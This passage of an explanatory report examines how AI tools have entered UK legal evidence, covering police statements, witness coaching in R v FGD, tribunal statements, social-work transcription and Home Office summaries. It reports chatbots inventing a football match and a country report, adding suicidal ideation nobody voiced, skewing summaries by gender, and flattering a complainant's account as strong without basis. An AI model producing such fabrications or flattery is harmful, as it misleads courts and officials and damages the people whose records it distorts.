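- A case summary helps prosecutors to decide whether to charge someone. They ask whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. A summary that hides the weak points could put a person on trial who should never have been there. The jury, however, hears the witnesses and not the summary, so it might still reach a sound verdict.
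- A statement from a witness to the events could affect the trial itself. It might be read aloud if nobody objected, or persuade a defendant to plead guilty. The sources quoted by Irish Legal News mention only victim impact statements and case summaries by name, but the force's phrase "evidential material" is broad enough to include this too.

The Court of Appeal quashes convictions it considers unsafe. A defendant convicted on a complainant's recorded interview and live evidence would probably struggle to show that the conviction was unsafe merely because the detective had used a chatbot for the summary. The defence would have a better argument if the detective's honesty had mattered at trial, for example if he had given evidence about how he obtained an account. Jurors might have believed him less if they had known that he had tried to influence the content of other documents.

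Prosecutors had to contact defence lawyers before the investigation finished because the prosecution has a duty to disclose material that might reasonably undermine its case or help the defence. Evidence that an investigator shaped documents to secure a charge could do both, and defence teams can't ask for chat logs they do not know about.

#### A second officer and the state of the inquiries

In August, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints about the police, began investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. The force had referred the matter on 23 June. This investigation is separate from the criminal one, though the two are easy to confuse. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy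 decisions, assess risk and justify decisions during criminal investigations, and entered sensitive case information into it.

Derbyshire police had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The IOPC is examining the detective's use of it between May 2025 and June 2026. It has served the detective with a gross misconduct notice, which tells an officer what the allegation is, but has made no finding.

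Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* identifies this person as a detective chief inspector and describes the criminal investigation as a separate incident involving another officer. Daily News only summarises other outlets' reporting, so it is weak evidence, but the allegations do differ. The IOPC's case concerns records in which a senior investigator explains decisions, not victims' statements. These records can still matter at trial because defence lawyers may examine them for flaws in the investigation. If a chatbot supplied the justification afterwards, the record would no longer show why the detective acted.

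The criminal investigation had led to no arrests or charges when Irish Legal News reported on it in June. Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026) still described an officer as under criminal investigation on 22 October. This suggests the investigation was continuing, though the article presents it as if it were new and may be repeating the news from June.

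Derbyshire's police force has not given up on AI. In September, Bisknell (2026) reported in *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the "global threat" from AI* that the policing boss thought the force was short of money and had no choice but to use AI to meet demand. By then, Murray had asked some forces to pause using AI to prepare court documents.

The officer in *Gibson* may be the Derbyshire detective under criminal investigation, but Dolan and Hill name no police force, and the similarities don't prove that they are the same person. Both have left frontline duties and are under investigation over several cases, and the alleged instruction in Derbyshire to maximise the impact of victims' statements closely resembles the prompt in *Gibson*. If they are the same person, the Court of Appeal has confirmed one example of what the Derbyshire sources describe; otherwise, at least two officers independently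 had the same idea. In either case, the court's findings about Gibson's VPS don't prove the claims about rape cases in Derbyshire.

### The invented football match in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police also relied on false material from Copilot, but apparently by accident. In 2025 the force was preparing material on a proposal to ban supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. According to a Sky News report carried by the radio station Vibe 107.6, the force gave the local Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at public events, information about a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that Copilot had invented.

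Liberty describes the error differently, as inaccurate information from Copilot about violence at a match in Amsterdam. In both accounts, officers failed to properly check what the chatbot had produced. The supporters were unable to attend. According to Liberty, a Home Affairs inquiry later found "serious damage to trust" in the local police. The chief constable has since retired.

The match was a hallucination in the strict sense and had serious consequences, but it was not witness evidence. Officers presented it to an advisory body rather than a court, nobody signed a statement of truth about having seen it, and no defendant faced conviction because of it. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* still uses the episode to explain the danger of AI in criminal cases, because the same kind of unchecked falsehood could enter a prosecution file.

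The West Midlands and *Gibson* problems need different safeguards. In the West Midlands, Copilot invented a fixture, apparently without being asked to. A rule that officers must verify every chatbot answer could have prevented the error, because an officer who looked up the fixture would have found that it did not exist. In *Gibson*, the officer got roughly what he had requested. Asking him to check the output would have achieved nothing, because he wanted it to be as emotional as possible. An outsider could not have looked up the victim's feelings either, so somebody other than the officer would have had to compare the VPS with the interview transcript or ask the victim whether the words were hers.

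## Witnesses who used AI to prepare or to answer questions

The judges in *Gibson* could trace two facts in the Copilot statement to the victim's police interview. An earlier interview also mattered in *R v FGD*, where nobody had tampered with a statement. The rape complainant had used AI to rehearse for cross-examination, and the trial judge halted the prosecution. On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026) describes the judgment as the first by an appeal court on AI-generated coaching in criminal proceedings.

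### The two documents on the complainant's phone

The complainant, whom the judges call "they" to protect their identity, had previously had casual consensual sex with the defendant but had ended this some weeks before the night in question. That night the complainant was under the influence of alcohol and drugs. The prosecution argued that the complainant would not have consented and was in no condition to do so, and that this must have been obvious to the defendant. The defendant denied penetration and said that, if it had happened, the complainant had consented. The prosecution had no other witness, so the case depended on whether a jury believed the complainant.

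Partway through the trial, a dispute over screenshots led the judge to order a download of the complainant's phone, which held two relevant documents. They contained a summary of what the complainant recalled of the night, followed by 24 questions written as a cross-examination, with suggested answers. The questions came under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity", "On Physical Evidence" and "On Your Behaviour After". The appeal judges thought the questions "highly pertinent".

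The introduction reads like a message from a supportive friend. It includes a warning that going through the night in detail will be hard, advice to have someone nearby, and an offer to pull everything together so that the complainant can see "how strong and consistent your account actually is". If the chatbot had only the complainant's account, it had no basis for calling that account strong. The praise could still have made the complainant more confident in court.

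When asked whom they had been communicating with, the complainant answered, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court". The defence did not accept this and thought the questions and answers might have come from a real person. The appeal went ahead on the assumption that AI had produced them, so no court has decided whether it did.

Nobody knows what the prompts were either. The complainant may have asked only what to expect at court, or may have asked for better answers on the weak points of the case. Without the prompts, a detail in the summary that the chatbot invented would look the same as one the complainant had typed in.

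### Why coaching by software is still coaching

The ban on coaching that the judges applied comes from *R v Momodou and Limani*. In February 2002, a violent disturbance broke out at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre in Bedfordshire, and fire destroyed half the building. The prosecution relied largely on evidence from officers employed there by the security company Group 4. Before the trial, Group 4's solicitors arranged training for some of these officers. Coltart (2025), a barrister, writes that the training included a mock exercise strikingly similar to the real events.

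Both sides agreed at trial that the training was "wholly inappropriate and improper", and the judge told the jury that witness training was unlawful. The jury still convicted Henry Momodou and Beher Limani of violent disorder, and the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in 2005.

The appeal judges in *Momodou* derived the ban from an older principle that witnesses should not discuss their evidence with each other or see each other's statements. A witness should give evidence "so far as practicable uninfluenced by what anyone else has said". The ban is meant to protect evidence from influence, so it does not depend on the trainer's identity or motives. The judges also ruled out one-to-one training by a person with no connection to the facts, whose position is similar to that of a chatbot that knows only what the witness has typed about the case.

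The same judgment allows familiarisation and gives guidance on how outside agencies should provide it. The guidance, as The Independent's *Friday Law Report* (2005) summarises it, has these main points:

- A solicitor or barrister, or someone responsible to one, should normally run or supervise the sessions, and nobody involved should have personal knowledge of the matters in issue.
- The material must bear no similarity to the issues in the trial, and nothing in it should trigger the witness's memory of the events.
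- If anyone starts to discuss the case, the trainer must stop the discussion and explain why it is not allowed.
- The organisers must keep a record of who attended and all the written material.

The Bar Council's *Witness Preparation* (2005) helps barristers apply these limits in civil as well as criminal cases. The Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, last reviewed it in November 2025. Coltart explains that a trainer must also avoid or stop a mock cross-examination that might give the evidence a "specious" quality by helping the witness sound plausible even when wrong.

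The documents in *FGD* break most of these rules. They concern the disputed night, retell the complainant's memories and supply answers. No lawyer supervised their production. They comply only with the rule on keeping written material, and only because the complainant hadn't deleted them.

One can still argue that a chatbot is different from a trainer. Witnesses are free to think about their evidence alone, and nobody has coached a complainant who imagines the cross-examination or writes likely questions and answers in a notebook. If the chatbot worked only from the complainant's own account, using it might seem to be just a more elaborate way of preparing alone.

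Unlike a notebook, a chatbot responds to what the witness writes. An answer it suggests will include some facts, leave out others and use words the witness might not have chosen. Even from a list of questions, a witness can learn where the other side is likely to attack, which is enough for an honest person to start shifting the emphasis of their evidence. The notebook argument is more persuasive if a chatbot supplies questions without answers, but questions about the disputed events would still trigger the witness's memory of them, which the *Momodou* guidance forbids even in familiarisation.

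The judges in *FGD* did not hear this argument. Paul Jarvis KC, who represented the prosecution on appeal, did not dispute that the documents were coaching. Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* says the court decided whether AI preparation can be coaching, but the judges were accepting a point that neither side contested. A later court could treat the point as open, but it probably wouldn't, because the judges added in general terms that coaching "by any means" is not permitted.

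They also said that all prosecution and defence witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence. This advice goes further than the ban because it would discourage witnesses even from asking a chatbot about courtroom procedure, which is lawful familiarisation. The caution makes sense because a witness who starts by asking where to sit can easily move on to asking what to say. Nervous witnesses can also get help from the Witness Service, whose routine familiarisation the *Momodou* guidance did not affect.

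Lady Justice May, who gave the judgment, said that witness training is forbidden "in all jurisdictions". She presumably meant the civil and family courts as well as the criminal ones, since lawyers in some other countries routinely prepare witnesses. Peters & Peters' *Don't prompt the witness* (2026) warns that this difference makes the risk greatest in international litigation. A chatbot that draws on text from those countries may also offer rehearsal as ordinary help.

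### Why the trial judge halted the case

The defence barrister, Mr Whitehouse, asked the court to halt the prosecution by ordering a stay for abuse of process, on the ground that a fair trial had become impossible. He mainly argued that no amount of cross-examination could separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's.

Suppose a witness says in court, "I had to hold on to the wall to stay upright," and a chatbot's suggested answers include a similar sentence. The cross-examiner can ask whether the witness really remembers the wall, but the witness may say yes and sincerely believe it. Cross-examination doesn't work well for exposing a false answer when the witness isn't lying and can't tell where the memory came from.

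The trial judge was Recorder Hay (a recorder is a part-time judge). At the hearing, he and the prosecution barrister, Mr Lamb, discussed at length whether the documents amounted to coaching. The recorder decided that they did, whoever or whatever had produced them. The prosecution had argued in writing that the trial could deal with any difficulties, but after that decision Mr Lamb seemed to accept that the only way forward was "by not proceeding".

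The recorder said he could not see what remedy was available. He ordered the stay, and the prosecution gave notice of appeal.

### Why the Court of Appeal reversed the stay

On a prosecution appeal of this kind, the judges can reverse a ruling only if it was wrong in law, involved an error of law or principle, or was one that no judge could reasonably have made. They decided that the recorder had wrongly concluded that a fair trial was impossible or, alternatively, had acted unreasonably in ordering a stay. They had some sympathy for him because of the prosecution's apparent concession.

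A stay is a last resort, so a judge must consider whether something less drastic would make the trial fair. The appeal judges found nothing in the written arguments, the hearing or the recorder's reasons to show which other steps he had considered. The court in *Momodou* had said that the trial process can almost always deal with such difficulties, even great ones. Jurors learn what has gone wrong, hear both barristers argue how much it matters, and receive the judge's directions before they decide.

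In *R v HGF*, another prosecution appeal from 2026, the prosecution had agreed to obtain CCTV footage from a hotel lobby but failed to do so, according to 25 Bedford Row, a London barristers' chambers. The footage would not have shown the alleged sexual assault in a hotel room, but it would have shown how the defendant and the complainant behaved as they arrived. The resulting prejudice made the trial unfair even though the prosecution had other evidence. Nothing said in court could replace the missing footage, whereas the jury in *FGD* could read the documents that had caused the problem.

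The judges also relied on the complainant's ABE interview, which the police had recorded soon after the first complaint, apparently years before the AI use. There were also text messages to friends from the time. All the evidence-in-chief would therefore be free of AI influence, and the jury would only have to compare the answers in cross-examination with the suggested ones. The recorder did not appear to have considered this.

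Their remaining reason was that everything the AI had provided to the complainant was on record, and the jury could see all of it or an agreed summary. Human coaching usually happens in private, and nobody can discover exactly what the trainer suggested.

This is a good reason, but the record covers only what the complainant received, not what they typed, so the jury would see one side of the conversation. The reason also depends on AI being the source. If the defence was right to suspect a real person, that person may have said other things to the complainant by phone or in person, and those conversations would be as hidden as any other coaching.

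*Momodou* helps the prosecution less than it first appears to. In *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)*, Lord Justice Judge (2005) described a case with a lot of evidence. Several officers recognised Momodou, and Limani appeared on CCTV. The trial judge refused a stay but withdrew the case against one defendant because the evidence against him came largely from trained witnesses. That defendant's position is closer to *FGD*, where the whole case rested on one coached witness. The Court of Appeal mentioned this withdrawal but noted that the report of *Momodou* gives no further details. Without the early interview, the comparison would have been a strong point for the defence.

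### Alternatives to a stay with only one witness

Jarvis suggested that the recorder could instead have adjourned to give the defence time to investigate the documents, and if necessary discharged the jury and started again. The recorder could also have let the defence recall the complainant for questioning about the documents, with copies for the jury, or given the jury robust directions. The defence could also have applied to exclude the complainant's evidence. Depending on the complainant's answers, it could have argued at the end of the prosecution case that there was no case to answer. The appeal judges suggested summarising the AI material in agreed facts, which the jury accepts without further proof.

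Whitehouse replied that some of these steps would have had the same result as a stay. The complainant was the only prosecution witness, so the case could not have continued without their evidence. A successful submission of no case to answer would also have ended the trial.

He was right about both outcomes, but they don't justify going straight to a stay. If the complainant had first answered questions about the documents, the recorder could have based his decision on those answers. The case could have continued if the complainant had explained that they had barely looked at the suggestions, or failed if they had admitted learning them by heart. A defendant who wins on a submission of no case to answer is also acquitted, whereas a stay leaves the accusation undecided.

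The argument also does not apply to an adjournment, a recall of the complainant, agreed facts or jury directions, all of which would let the case continue. Whitehouse's objection to directions was more serious. The suggested answers concerned the central part of the complainant's evidence, and he said that no direction could help jurors work out how much influence those answers had had.

Comparing the testimony with the earlier police interview would help with some answers. Suppose the defence asks why a complainant sent a friendly message the next morning, and the complainant says they were trying to act normally. If they had told the police this years earlier, the chatbot can't have been the source. If the explanation first appears among the chatbot's suggested answers, jurors have a reason to be suspicious. But the police may never have asked about the message, and the complainant may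 have typed the explanation into the chatbot from memory. The missing prompts could show whether that happened, and an adjournment would have given the defence a chance to look for them.

The source of some answers would remain uncertain after all this, but the trial could still be fair to the defendant because jurors must be sure of guilt before they convict. If they can't tell whether a crucial answer came from memory or from a chatbot, they should give it little weight, and acquit if the remaining evidence isn't enough.

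That works only if jurors notice the uncertainty and act on it. A witness who has practised may sound more convincing, and a direction to be careful may not undo that impression. The judges in *Momodou* wrote, based on the courts' experience rather than any experiment, that jurors "lean over backwards" to prevent unfairness. The Court of Appeal's decision in *FGD* relies on the same trust in juries. It is probably right on these facts, because the interview and the documents give the jury solid evidence to consider.

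### What would happen without an early recording

Dechert points out that the facts of *FGD* allowed a court to cure the prejudice, but that this "will not always be the case". Many witnesses never give an ABE interview. An eyewitness to a fight, for example, will usually have given the police a written statement instead, and the defence can question the witness about any differences between that statement and their evidence in court. The statement is a weaker check than an ABE interview, because an officer may have chosen the wording and left out hesitations. It is weaker still if the officer used a chatbot to write it, as in *Gibson*.

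The reasoning in *FGD* would help much less if the witness had consulted a chatbot before speaking to the police. A person who is unsure whether what happened to them was a crime might well do this. The recorded interview would then come after the AI's suggestions, so the jury could not use it to identify them. Messages sent at the time, medical evidence or other witnesses might still do so. If there was no such evidence and the witness had deleted the chat, the case would look more like *HGF*, because the jury could never see the material it needed. A judge might then exclude the evidence or even order a stay. *Momodou* confirms that a court can halt a case because of what a third party did, even if the prosecution is blameless.

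Criminal defendants can also use chatbots. A stay of proceedings would make no sense, because a defendant could then escape trial by being coached. Excluding the defendant's own account would be an extreme step. The prosecution would most likely ask about the chatbot in front of the jury.

Coltart already worries about such questions when a defendant has had lawful familiarisation. The *Momodou* guidance makes defence lawyers responsible for telling the judge about familiarisation by outside agencies. Coltart finds this troubling because defendants otherwise have only limited duties of disclosure. The duty would probably lead to few disclosures about defendants who rehearse with a chatbot at home, since their lawyers may never hear about it.

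It is not clear whether the retrial in *FGD* has taken place. The Court of Appeal directed that the case come before the Crown Court's senior judge within two weeks and be retried as soon as possible, because the allegations were already old. Peters & Peters, writing on 26 July, mention no retrial. The judges left out identifying details so that they could publish their judgment before a retrial ended, and they referred to the defendant by random initials. Readers might therefore not recognise the case in a newspaper report of the verdict.

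### The witness with smart glasses

The complainant in *FGD* used AI before going to court. In another 2026 case, *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors*, a witness received help while giving evidence. Judge Agnello (2026) decided the case, a High Court dispute over who owned Oneta, a company with two properties in south-east England. Laimonas Jakstys, who lives in Lithuania, wanted the court to declare that he and a Lithuanian company were the owners and to reinstate him as a director.

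Jakstys began his evidence through an interpreter on the afternoon of 19 January, and paused noticeably before his answers. After several questions, Sarah Walker, the barrister for the other side, told the judge that she could hear interference coming from around him. The interpreter beside him could hear it too. Jakstys turned out to be wearing smart glasses, and the judge told him to take them off. A few questions later, a voice came from the mobile phone in his inner jacket pocket. The judge had the phone and glasses handed to Jakstys's solicitor. At the end of the day, the barristers switched on the glasses, which connected to the phone.

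Jakstys denied using the glasses to receive answers. He said he thought ChatGPT had caused the voice, an explanation the judge found lacked any credibility. His call log showed repeated calls that day to a contact named "abra kadabra", the last at 13:27, three minutes before he was due to start. He said this was a taxi driver and that he had been calling to say he did not know when he would finish. Three days later his barrister told the court that Jakstys had been robbed of his two phones and his passport. Jakstys produced no police report.

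The judge found that the last call had stayed connected to the glasses during his evidence, until he lost the phone, and that someone had been coaching him. Walker argued that the coach was Paulius Miliauskas, a Lithuanian lawyer who had acted for Jakstys and was the only person watching the trial by video link. The judge accepted that Miliauskas had been on the link but said she did not need to identify the coach. She ordered the link switched off the next morning.

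On these findings a person, not an AI, supplied the answers in *Oneta*, and ChatGPT was only an excuse. Jakstys may have thought that a chatbot sounded more innocent than a lawyer on the phone. After *FGD* that excuse would be little use, because help from a chatbot during cross-examination would also be coaching.

Judge Agnello heard and weighed Jakstys's evidence, did not believe it, and rejected it "in its entirety". Bristows also describes the evidence as excluded, but that would mean the judge refused to consider it. In a civil trial without a jury, a judge can reject evidence and continue with the case, so she didn't have to choose between a stay and a direction to jurors, as Recorder Hay did.

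The coaching was only one of the judge's reasons for distrusting Jakstys. His written statements were supposed to comply with Practice Direction 57AC, but they were full of argument and opinion, and he eventually admitted that Miliauskas and his solicitor had helped with them. He could not answer many questions about their contents. He claimed he could not read English, yet he had signed several documents in English, including an earlier witness statement. He had also signed a certificate about disclosing relevant documents but had not checked his emails for them. The judge would have had good grounds for distrusting him even if he had never worn the glasses, so the case does not show how much coaching alone would have damaged his credibility.

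His loss of credibility mattered because there were few documents from the time. The defendants relied on a settlement agreement in which Jakstys agreed to hand over the company. He denied signing it. A document examiner instructed by both sides found strong evidence that the signature was his, but also "very strong evidence" that the agreement in its present form was not genuine. The judge still upheld the agreement. She believed the three witnesses who described the signing, and noted that someone must have provided the valid company log-in codes written into the text. Legal Futures' *High Court* reports that she ordered costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous to the winning side than the standard basis.

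Unlike the jury at a retrial in *FGD*, Judge Agnello had no record of the coaching. The call log showed when Jakstys had made calls but not what anyone said to him, so she could not tell which of his answers had been prompted. But she could watch how he answered without the glasses. He hesitated, asked for questions to be repeated and often said that he could not remember. His barrister suggested that the interpreting might explain this. The judge disagreed and concluded that he was buying time or had a script to follow.

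Legal Futures also quotes Saara Idelbi, a barrister who expects the next coach to be an AI. She mentions anecdotes about people without lawyers who already use a chatbot's voice mode in court to help them respond to judges. The court noticed Jakstys's glasses because two people near him heard a noise, and it learned about the call because his phone began to play the voice aloud. Idelbi points out that a chatbot could display text on the lenses or speak through an earbud without causing the same interference.

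## AI-written statements and records in civil, family and immigration cases

Judge Agnello rejected everything Jakstys said after finding that someone had coached him while he was giving evidence. Judges in employment, family and immigration cases have instead had to decide how much weight to give statements that a chatbot helped to write. Witnesses often admit using the chatbot when asked. Most of these decisions come from tribunals, where people often have no lawyer to draft their statements. The decisions mainly concern accounts worded by AI, and no judge appears to have traced a false event in a witness's statement to a chatbot.

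### Employment tribunals

Witnesses in employment tribunals usually give their evidence-in-chief as a written statement. They adopt it as true and then answer questions about it, as the Belfast law firm Tughans explains in *AI in employment disputes*. If a chatbot wrote the statement, its wording therefore becomes part of the witness's evidence, as it does in a civil trial.

The most careful reasoning on how to weigh such a statement comes from an earlier case, *Mr F Warrener-Iglesias v Coretech Security Services Limited*, which Employment Judge Ferguson heard in Bristol in November 2023. The claimant, who had no lawyer, argued that discrimination law protected his beliefs as philosophical beliefs. He had used ChatGPT on his statement, and Ferguson gave some parts of it less weight than others. The passages that most obviously came from ChatGPT were mainly platitudes and bare assertions,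 which were weak evidence whoever wrote them. Ferguson gave them "still less weight" because they were not the claimant's own words.

Other passages, about the claimant's life, influences and activities, seemed to be his own material in more formal language, and Ferguson thought he should not be penalised for them. ChatGPT might have prompted him to add things because it "knows what boxes need to be ticked", but the judge considered this very similar to what a solicitor does when taking a client's instructions. The claimant still lost because none of his beliefs qualified.

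The comparison with a solicitor is only partly right, because a chatbot can also answer its own questions, and a client who finds an answer plausible may leave it in. Ferguson's approach still usefully directs attention to the content. A statement full of dates, places and names that the other side can check loses little value if ChatGPT phrased it.

The claimant in *Miss E Kaloudi Tsikni v Mr M Kontis and Alphakon Limited* used AI tools to generate her statement, and the tribunal knew this when it weighed the evidence. It recalled her to give evidence about her harassment allegations in Greek through an interpreter. This tested the statement because she had to give her account herself, without relying on English written by ChatGPT. The tribunal upheld six of her seven allegations of sexual harassment.

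Kontis and his company asked the tribunal to reconsider, complaining among other things about the claimant's use of ChatGPT. Employment Judge Khan refused in September 2025 because they had had "ample opportunity" to test her evidence. Khan did not explain in that decision how far the panel had discounted her written statement. But the result shows that a claimant can use AI to write her evidence and still be believed on the most serious part of her case.

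Live questioning can also go badly for the witness. The Law Gazette reported in January 2025 on a woman who said her employer had unfairly dismissed her for whistleblowing about mouldy cheese. Her written submissions and witness statements were wordy but mostly relevant, while her oral arguments were vague. It appeared to Employment Judge Adkinson that she had used ChatGPT to write the documents and then added her own details. He had "a strong feeling" that she did not understand the claim she was pursuing.

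Lewis Silkin's *AI in the employment tribunal* (2025) also questions whether witnesses who have relied heavily on AI really understand their statements and stand by them. But a person can remember events clearly and still be unable to explain whistleblowing law, so Adkinson's comparison is better evidence of how well the woman understood her legal case than of how well she remembered the cheese.

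#### Two decisions in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's industrial tribunals, which do the work of employment tribunals there, took contrasting views within weeks of each other in early 2026. In *Humphrey v Martin*, the owner of a skin clinic represented herself and admitted under cross-examination that AI had helped with "setting out" her evidence. The claimant's barrister argued that the statement deserved less weight because it was not in her words. The tribunal disagreed, as she had adopted the content as her evidence and nobody had raised a specific concern about it. The tribunal did not think less of her for using AI.

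The claimant in the other case, John Hegarty, had worked for the fire service since 2003 and wanted promotion to station commander. *Hegarty v Northern Ireland Fire and Rescue Service* (Elliott, 2026) concerned adjustments for his dyslexia in the selection process. A judge had told him at an earlier hearing to keep argument out of his witness statement. He filed one with few facts and a good deal of argument, and had to supply missing evidence during cross-examination.

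Hegarty admitted using AI but said he had used it only to analyse the law. The earlier judge had mentioned a decision called *Dornan* to warn him of a difficulty in his claim, but the AI analysis misled Hegarty into thinking it helped him. Irish Legal News' *Northern Ireland employment judge in AI warning* reports that Employment Judge Sheils called the use of AI "a very disturbing development", because witnesses adopt their statements as sworn testimony.

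The tribunal said that the AI use had "cast a shadow" over the statement's validity and weight. It did not need to decide how much the AI use affected either, because it found Hegarty's evidence unreliable throughout and dismissed the claim for being out of time. He would probably have lost even if he had written the statement without AI.

Tughans thinks the two decisions are consistent with each other and with *Warrener-Iglesias*, and this seems right. The clinic owner's statement served its purpose, but Hegarty's did not, because it mixed fact with argument. The Chancellor struck out parts of Mr Goldberger's statement in the Wetherspoon case for the same fault, years before ChatGPT existed.

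The civil courts start from a stricter position. The White Book, the standard practitioners' guide to civil procedure, concludes that the rules' emphasis on a witness's own words and personal knowledge "generally appears to preclude" drafting statements with generative AI. Under that view, the clinic owner would have been at fault even though nobody doubted her facts. The Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration for witnesses reflects a similar view.

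### A family case in which nobody could explain the process

Judges can separate a witness's material from a chatbot's only if they can find out what the chatbot did. In *M v F*, a 2026 fact-finding hearing in the Family Court to decide whether disputed events had happened, the judge apparently could not. In *AI in the family courts*, a family lawyer who writes on Substack as julia507 relays a report that a witness had used AI to help prepare a statement, and that the judge was still not entirely clear about the process after the witness had answered detailed questions about it.

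She warns that her account is second-hand and that the full judgment had not been published when she wrote. She also argues that nobody can properly test something if people can't explain how it was made. That goes a little too far, because a judge can compare a statement with text messages, medical records and the other parent's evidence without knowing how anyone drafted it. But the judge can no longer treat the witness's choice of words as a clue, for instance when a parent says "pushed" in one document and "attacked" in another.

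### Social workers' AI transcripts and summaries

Family courts also receive AI-written text from professionals who are not trying to deceive anyone. Social workers increasingly record conversations with families and use AI tools to produce a transcript, a summary or a draft case note. If a council later asks a court to take a child into care, it must prove that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. A parent's statements to a social worker can be an important part of that proof, and family courts can accept a note of the conversation as evidence.

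A tool can add words the speaker did not say to the note at two stages, transcription and summary. When traffic noise, people talking over each other or long silences leave gaps in the transcript, some tools use a language model to fill them with plausible words. When the tool summarises, it replaces the speaker's words with shorter and more official ones. If a mother who has not slept for a week says, "I can't go on like this," the summary might report that she expressed suicidal thoughts, because those words often appear in that context in social work records. The social worker might then approve the note because they have four more visits that day.

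A social worker told researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, that an AI summary had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never talked about it, according to Social Work Today. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, says the research also identified false details and "gibberish" as risks.

The institute published its study, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law. They found enthusiasm for the tools, which many social workers said saved them time. Imogen Parker of the institute accepts in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care.

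Eichler's *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (2026) reports that interviewees disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them. Councils had mostly evaluated the tools for efficiency, and less for their effect on the people in the records. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the institute as calling the evaluation "limited and light-touch". The uncertainty about checking also matters to social workers because they could face professional or legal repercussions for a mistake in a note, as Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports.

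Interviews with 39 people can establish that such errors happen and how busy professionals miss them, but not how often they happen, because the researchers did not compare a sample of AI notes with the recordings. Social workers can also report only the errors they noticed. Even a low error rate could affect many families, since CARE reports that 85 local authorities use the tools in social care.

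Even a careful reader would miss some distortions. Social Work Today describes a separate study of AI summaries of long-term care records from one English council. Some models consistently played down women's health problems and needs compared with men's, and the summaries about men were much more likely to include words such as "disabled" and "complex". Every sentence in such a summary could be true, so the person checking it would have to notice what was missing.

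#### The September 2026 warning

In September the legal charity JUSTICE warned of "significant risks" for family justice, as Hilborne (2026) reports in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*. Ellen Lefley, its deputy legal director, relied on the Ada Lovelace Institute's findings, so her warning is not independent evidence that the tools make mistakes. She also argued that, because some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard, the court would have no recording to check if a parent then said, "I never said that."

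Courts are supposed to finish care cases within 26 weeks, and many take longer, so a recording deleted after 30 days will usually be gone well before the final hearing, and possibly before the parent has seen the note.

Lefley also described the opposite danger, known as the liar's dividend. A parent who did talk about suicide could deny it and blame the AI, knowing that nobody can play the conversation back. Keeping the recording would reduce both dangers. Lefley noted that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases.

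Her example of a false report of suicidal thoughts reaching a family court was hypothetical, and neither she nor the institute is reported to have found a judgment that relied on such a report. This is only mildly reassuring, because a parent might have only their own word to expose the error. But parents have always disputed social workers' notes, and social workers also make mistakes when they write from memory at the end of the day. An AI transcript would probably be better evidence than those notes if the recording were kept, but without the recording it may look more exact than it is.

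### A translated letter and the Home Office's own records

Immigration judges often depend on evidence originally in another language, and chatbots can now translate it cheaply. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, discusses a First-tier Tribunal decision of 5 October 2026 about an Egyptian asylum case. A witness, YR, had written a letter certifying that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. When Judge Williams asked how he had drafted it, YR replied that he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it.

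The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to a "formal affidavit format" or to use "more neutral wording". When asked directly about AI, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and had his daughter compare the two versions. The judge thought it unfortunate that the appellant's solicitors had not spotted the sentence before filing the letter, and that a witness due to give oral evidence had not made a proper statement with a statement of truth.

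Mr Lack, who argued against the appellant, said that YR's account of the appellant's political involvement went beyond the appellant's own. He did not link this discrepancy to the translation or suggest that the translation made the evidence worth less. But a translation can create that kind of discrepancy. An Arabic phrase for a respected member might come out in English as something grander. The leftover sentence showed that YR had used a chatbot, but not whether ChatGPT had translated the letter or composed it. The best way to find out would have been for somebody other than the witness's daughter to compare the Arabic original with the English.

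The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, also uses AI. In one case that julia507 describes, it refused a woman asylum partly on the basis of an official country report that supposedly confirmed she could safely return to Morocco. A senior judge found that the report appeared never to have existed, and said the refusal letter had the hallmarks of AI use. The finding about the report is much firmer than the suspicion that AI was used to write the letter. The apparently invented material was a factual record, used against a woman who could not easily have known that it was missing.

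The campaign group Open Rights Group said in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that the Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision. One summarises the claimant's case and the other answers queries about asylum policy. Claimants are not told that AI has summarised their cases. Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and the error rate in spot checks was higher than in the pilot. Like an error in a social worker's note, an error in a summary could attribute to a claimant something they never said, and an official could then find the claimant inconsistent for contradicting it.

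### The Upper Tribunal's warning of "an existential threat"

Four days after the decision in *AA*, the press reported a much stronger statement about AI from the Upper Tribunal. The tribunal was hearing ten appeals that showed signs of abuse, and used its decisions in five of them to issue guidance to judges on spotting fraud. In *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*, Rose (2026) reports that the judges wrote that AI's ability to generate documents could pose "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system".

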